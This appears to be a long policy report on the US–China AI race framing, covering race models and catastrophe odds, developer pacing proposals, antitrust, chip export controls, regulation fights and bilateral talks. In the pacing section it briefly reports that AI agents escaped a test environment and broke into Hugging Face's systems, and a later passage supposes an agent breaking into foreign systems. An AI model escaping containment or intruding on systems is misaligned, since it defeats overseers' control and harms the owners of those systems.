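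| Developers | What they do | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five | Race | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three | Race | 18 | 75% |
| Two | Race | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | One nearly stops its research, and the others respond | – | 57% |
| Three | Follow a common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three | Follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

In this model, merging two of the three developers would help a lot, but a common rule would help much more. A single developer would behave as three do under the common rule, since the formula gives 0.25 percent when N is 1. An agreement could therefore, in principle, make the world as safe as a monopoly would, without giving one company all the power. If only one developer adopts the restraint, it achieves only 27 percent of what it would if it bound every developer.

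Gan's 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If he starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The benefit also depends on how much safety researchers can learn while AI hardly improves. Gan assumes they learn at a steady rate, but if they need more capable models to study, a long delay would help much less. With no safety learning at all, developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

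Gan also tests an extreme form of openness in which every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. No developer can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But publishing everything would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model doesn't include.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms leads them to spend more on speed and less on safety. They conclude that consolidation can help in some circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues also recommended encouraging teams to merge.

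None of these models measures the harm that a merged developer could do with its power. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. This is also a problem for the "entente", because a democracy that won the race could stop being one. Keeping several developers gives a government and the public other developers to turn to, though it doesn't remove the danger.

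### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had paused parts of its work after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

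Chatbot subscribers sued almost at once, filing their case on 18 September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

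American antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to slow down is more likely to violate it. Several executives expressing the same opinion is weak evidence of an agreement, since they may share the same worries. But if Gan is right, an agreement would reduce the risk more than companies slowing down separately.

On 29 September, Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In his model, the accord could make AI safer by leading developers to put more resources into safety, but it wouldn't slow the race. If all three developers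 in the model raised safety's share of their computing power from 5 to 25 percent, they would race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

Anthropic and OpenAI made more specific proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is a small example of a leader using part of its lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner had hoped the United States would. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the postponement would delay dangerous AI by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work were continuing.

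Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on a limit on AI capability and to raise it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. This closely resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance no faster than safety research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested metric was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

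Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI but thought the measure, perplexity, was easy to game. He argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that limiting it would push developers toward more training by trial and error. A developer could stay under the limit while its agents became much better at hacking. Any agreement would need several measures, and outsiders would have to apply them to unreleased models as well.

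Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their own position, and Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly benefit them. How much a rule would protect them depends on its details. Expensive licences would hurt newcomers most. A ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first and let everyone else catch up, so it would be an unlikely choice for companies trying to protect their lead. But it could also save them billions of dollars in research, which they might keep as profit instead of cutting prices.

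When a developer does less research, customers could gain because it has more computing power left to serve them, or lose because they have to wait longer for better models. Gan concludes that the law should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. He notes that the Justice Department already weighs the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and technical standards against their harm to competition. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), *AI & Antitrust*, most experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice for a first agreement, because a broad exemption could also protect companies that used safety meetings to discuss prices.

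An agreement is easier to reach and check when there are few developers. With three companies, three pairs have to trust each other, and with nine, 36 pairs do. But an agreement among American companies alone can't last much longer than their lead over China, which was about three months in December 2026. Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than that lead. Gan's common rule would take 51 months longer than racing, so it would need either Chinese developers to join or chip controls that held them back for years.

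## What has the race framing done to policy?

American officials have used the race with China to justify restricting chip sales, relaxing federal rules on AI and putting AI into the armed forces faster. They have also used it to justify selling chips to China. The race argument didn't stop three states from regulating frontier developers. Researchers have hardly measured how much the argument affects policy. Politicians often mention China in support of things they already wanted, so a law that follows a speech about China is weak evidence that the speech influenced policy.

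### Chip controls, tightened and loosened

Under the Biden administration's export rule of October 2022, a chip's score was the number of operations it could do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working with. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored roughly 15,800, and its connections also met the speed threshold.

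Nvidia responded with the H800, the chip that DeepSeek used, which kept the processing power but slowed the connections to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, officials dropped the condition about connections, so the H800 needed a licence too.

Washington has changed direction several times since then, and each time officials could say that they were helping America win.

| Date | What Washington did | How it might help America win |
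|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Slows Chinese progress towards AGI and military AI |
| Oct 2023 | Extended the restrictions to the H800 | Same |
| Jan 2025 | Announced limits on the chips most other countries could buy | Keeps the largest clusters in America and a few allied countries |
| Apr 2025 | Blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip | Slows Chinese progress |
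| May 2025 | Dropped the January limits before they took effect | Gets other countries to build on American technology |
| Aug 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for 15 percent of the revenue | Keeps Chinese developers dependent on American chips |
| Dec 2025 | Agreed to allow the H200, for a 25 percent share | Same |
| Nov 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Protects the American lead |

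The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. It scores more than three times the limit that Biden's officials set for chips sold to China. They cited the AI race to justify that limit, and Trump's officials cited the same race when they agreed to sell China the H200. Nvidia and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed the stricter controls that Anthropic wanted, according to Transformer.

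Selling chips to China also seems to have had less effect than either side expected. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because they wanted to build their own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right, the sales have not kept China dependent on American hardware and can't have done much to speed up Chinese developers.

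The most recent restriction addresses a gap in the earlier ones, which let Chinese companies rent the best chips in other countries even when they couldn't import them. Since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for advanced chips, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

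Officials who accept the race framing may support or oppose selling chips, depending on whether they think the prize is AGI or market share and on which companies and advisers they listen to. But the framing does seem to make almost any event a reason for more effort. Liu and Widder found that American officials responded to DeepSeek's R1, an efficient Chinese model, by concluding that America needed to build data centres faster, though it could have suggested that America needed fewer than planned. They describe a circle in which officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as evidence of a race.

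### Fights over regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urging Californians to contact their representatives. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

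Opponents of the bill won, but China probably wasn't the main reason. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom against the bill, and the AI Now Institute quotes them summarizing their concern as the effect on "the innovation economy of California". In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He also had reasons unrelated to China to avoid annoying the many AI companies in his state. Anthropic, which worries about China more openly than most developers, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain.

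The China argument was much more prominent in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the ban in May as part of a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China", a lobbyist who said separate state laws would "only slow us down", and advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, also ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race that year.

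On 1 July 2025, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters such as Ted Cruz voted with the majority once it was clear they had lost. The ban failed even though its supporters' party controlled both houses and the president backed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that it would override state laws protecting children and musicians. State attorneys general and governors from both parties objected to losing their powers.

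Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Senate vote is a clear exception. It suggests that the argument works best when no one powerful stands to lose from the policy, and less well against concerns about children's safety or states' rights.

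Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also backed a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose candidates whose policies would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

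### The federal government's own rules

Supporters of the race framing had more success where the president could act alone. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Vice President JD Vance later made the race argument, warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China).

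Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is unusually direct evidence because he named the safety risk and gave the race as his reason for accepting it. Most officials say that racing and safety are compatible, which makes it hard to tell what they have given up.

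The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included two of the proposals that OpenAI had tied to beating China: faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. It did not include another, looser copyright rules. The overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan, because Trump's advisers wanted to build data centres and cut rules before OpenAI wrote to them.

Hine and Floridi (2025) argue in *Winning the AI Race?* that the plan largely continued the strategy of earlier administrations, which had also tried to stay ahead of China and encourage innovation at home. They think the new part was its use of AI policy in America's culture wars, such as the demand for "ideologically neutral" AI systems. The plan also called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk. Removing a reference to climate change doesn't speed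 up AI training, so officials must have had other reasons for including that part in a document called "Winning the Race".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. Whether or not this is true, the belief gives officials a reason to reject any proposed rule without weighing its costs and benefits. Arbel and Tokson point out that governments do weigh the costs and benefits of rules for medicines, cars and coal-fired power plants, which also face foreign competition.

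### Laws that passed anyway

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. SB 1047 would have required specific precautions, including a way to shut a model down completely, whereas SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

New York and Illinois followed, even after Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge laws like these. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul cut that fine from $10 million before signing the bill in December 2025. Illinois's July 2026 law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison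 Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028.

State legislators heard the China argument for years, but the laws they passed grew stricter in some respects. The argument may still have weakened those laws. Companies also lobbied against them for other reasons, including cost and the inconvenience of following different rules in each state, and nobody has worked out how much the China argument contributed.

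The federal government's actions in the summer of 2026 fit even less well with the idea that racing means deregulation. In June Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine the best models for up to 30 days before their release. The order said it wasn't creating a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

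If the withdrawn models included Fable 5, Washington took the world's leading model off the market for 19 days. A government might do that to keep powerful technology away from China, since selling access to a model can put its abilities in foreign hands, but not if it cared only about speed. The race framing can therefore support much stricter control of American companies than SB 1047 would have imposed. SB 1047 at least had published requirements and was passed by a legislature, whereas a developer facing an export order may not know in advance what will satisfy officials.

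People who want to slow down have adopted the framing too. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, but only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead over China. That lead is only about three months, so his condition rules out a long pause unless China agrees to one too.

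### Europe's fear of falling behind

European politicians worry about falling behind the United States as well as China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance warned them that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity there to companies building data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". That month, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. In April it published a plan for Europe to become "a global leader" in AI, and in November it proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months.

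The AI Now Institute attributes this change to several causes, including the success of right-wing parties, security concerns and pressure from Trump. Fear of falling behind is clearly one of them, but European governments might have softened their rules for the sake of trade with America even if they had no hope of catching up. They also kept the rules on general-purpose models. The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

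### Counts and experiments

None of the cases so far can show what would have happened without the race framing. Nobody can rerun the Senate vote without the advertisements about China, for example. Studies could help by counting how often people use the idea of a race, or by testing what happens when they hear it.

Researchers at Georgetown University took the first approach, searching more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as a competition. They recorded whether each writer or speaker used the idea to explain events, used it to argue for a change, or criticised it.

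The number of articles that used the race framing kept growing, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan that supposedly started American fears. The researchers also counted rivalry between companies and phrases such as "battle for talent", so the early peak doesn't mean that Americans were worried about China earlier than people think. Most uses of the framing explained events, though the share that argued for a change or criticised the idea was growing. In the United States, the people who used it to argue for change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Elsewhere, they came mostly from the French and Russian governments.

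This fits the other evidence about who promoted the framing, but the sample is narrow. Two of the three publications are written mainly for people interested in defence and foreign policy, and the sample ends before GPT-3, ChatGPT and the chip controls.

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried the second approach in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published the following year. They randomly divided respondents into four groups. The first read only that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The second also read an argument that America should invest more to stay ahead. The third read that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents with weapons that neither country fully understood. The fourth read an appeal to the common interests of humanity.

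Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

On average people agreed weakly with both. The argument for staying ahead made little difference to either answer, and neither did the appeal to humanity. Only the warning about accidents had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. (That percentage depends on how one turns answers such as "somewhat agree" into numbers, so the direction is more informative than the size.)

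The experiment doesn't quite test whether the race framing works on the public, because all four groups read that an arms race was beginning and there was no comparison group that hadn't. It compared arguments for racing with warnings about the dangers of a race. It also took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, when most people had little reason to care about AI policy.

It could have missed modest effects as well. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a message changes support for a policy by d, starting from about 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

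n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

people. For a change of 5 percentage points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 in each group. With 500 in each group, which is roughly what Zhang and Dafoe had, the smallest change they could reliably detect would be about 9 points. A message that moved 5 percent of voters could easily decide an election and still not show up.

Very few published experiments vary only the message about China, and ordinary polls can't replace them. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. Gallup didn't mention in the question that China might catch up, and doing so might reduce the 80 percent a lot or hardly at all.

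A better experiment would describe the same safety law to everyone and vary one sentence. The first group would read no argument against the law. The second would read that it might slow American companies, the third that foreign rivals might catch up as a result, and the fourth that China might catch up as a result. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of naming China rather than mentioning foreign competition in general. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a question about selling chips, because people who want to beat China could reasonably answer either way.

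Even that would measure public opinion, but officials and legislators made most of these decisions. Researchers could send randomly varied briefings to legislators' staff and ask which bills they would recommend. Advertisers could also choose at random which cities see advertisements about China before a state vote. Comparing votes before and after a Chinese release such as R1 or Kimi K3 is easier but less convincing, because a release changes the actual gap between the countries as well as what people say about it.

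### Talks between rivals

Critics also claim that the framing prevents cooperation with China. Their most specific evidence is an account from Samm Sacks, who attended an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the same week the White House published its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line, which says that America is in a race for "global dominance". The participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

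This is one person's complaint, heard second-hand, but the problem is plausible. A Chinese official who proposes slowing down for safety has to answer colleagues who point out that the Americans have just promised not to slow down. The effect on official policy is less obvious. Days after the American plan came out, the Chinese government published its own plan calling for international cooperation on AI.

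Americans who deal with China can also face criticism. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Around the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

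Within months, Scott Bessent was negotiating with China about AI. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May to start official talks, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first of Trump's presidency. The race framing evidently didn't stop the two governments from talking under either Trump or Biden.

| Date | What the two governments did | What they left open |
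|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva | Issued no joint statement |
| Nov 2024 | Agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How to check |
| May 2026 | Agreed to start a new series of talks | The agenda |
| Sep 2026 | Set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count |
| Nov 2026 | Agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | What counts as involvement |

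The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. They didn't agree on what to call the subject. The White House's announcement was about "super intelligence", while the official Chinese account, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

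Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving one of its models. This could be very useful if, for example, an American agent broke into Chinese systems and Chinese officials had to decide within hours whether the American government had sent it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

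Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new restrictions on foreign data centres took effect. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it could have little effect in practice, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute would still count as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

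On civilian AI the two leaders were further apart. Trump rejected global regulation because it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts expected the new chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Others thought Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi that year, while Xi had strengthened his position (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

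Nothing in the table would make either country develop AI more slowly. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to stay ahead. The race framing does not prevent cooperation, but the record suggests that governments that believe they are racing will agree to avoid accidents and refuse anything that would slow them down.

The Cold War is evidence against even the weaker claim. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The ban restricted both sides' weapons programmes while they were widely understood to be in an arms race. However, each government could detect the other's tests from a distance, whereas neither the United States nor China can yet see what the other is training in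 its data centres. The lack of limits on AI in 2026 may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of verifying compliance as to politicians' talk of a race.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing there to exchange safety test results or to let inspectors into a few data centres would be a first step towards limits each side could check.
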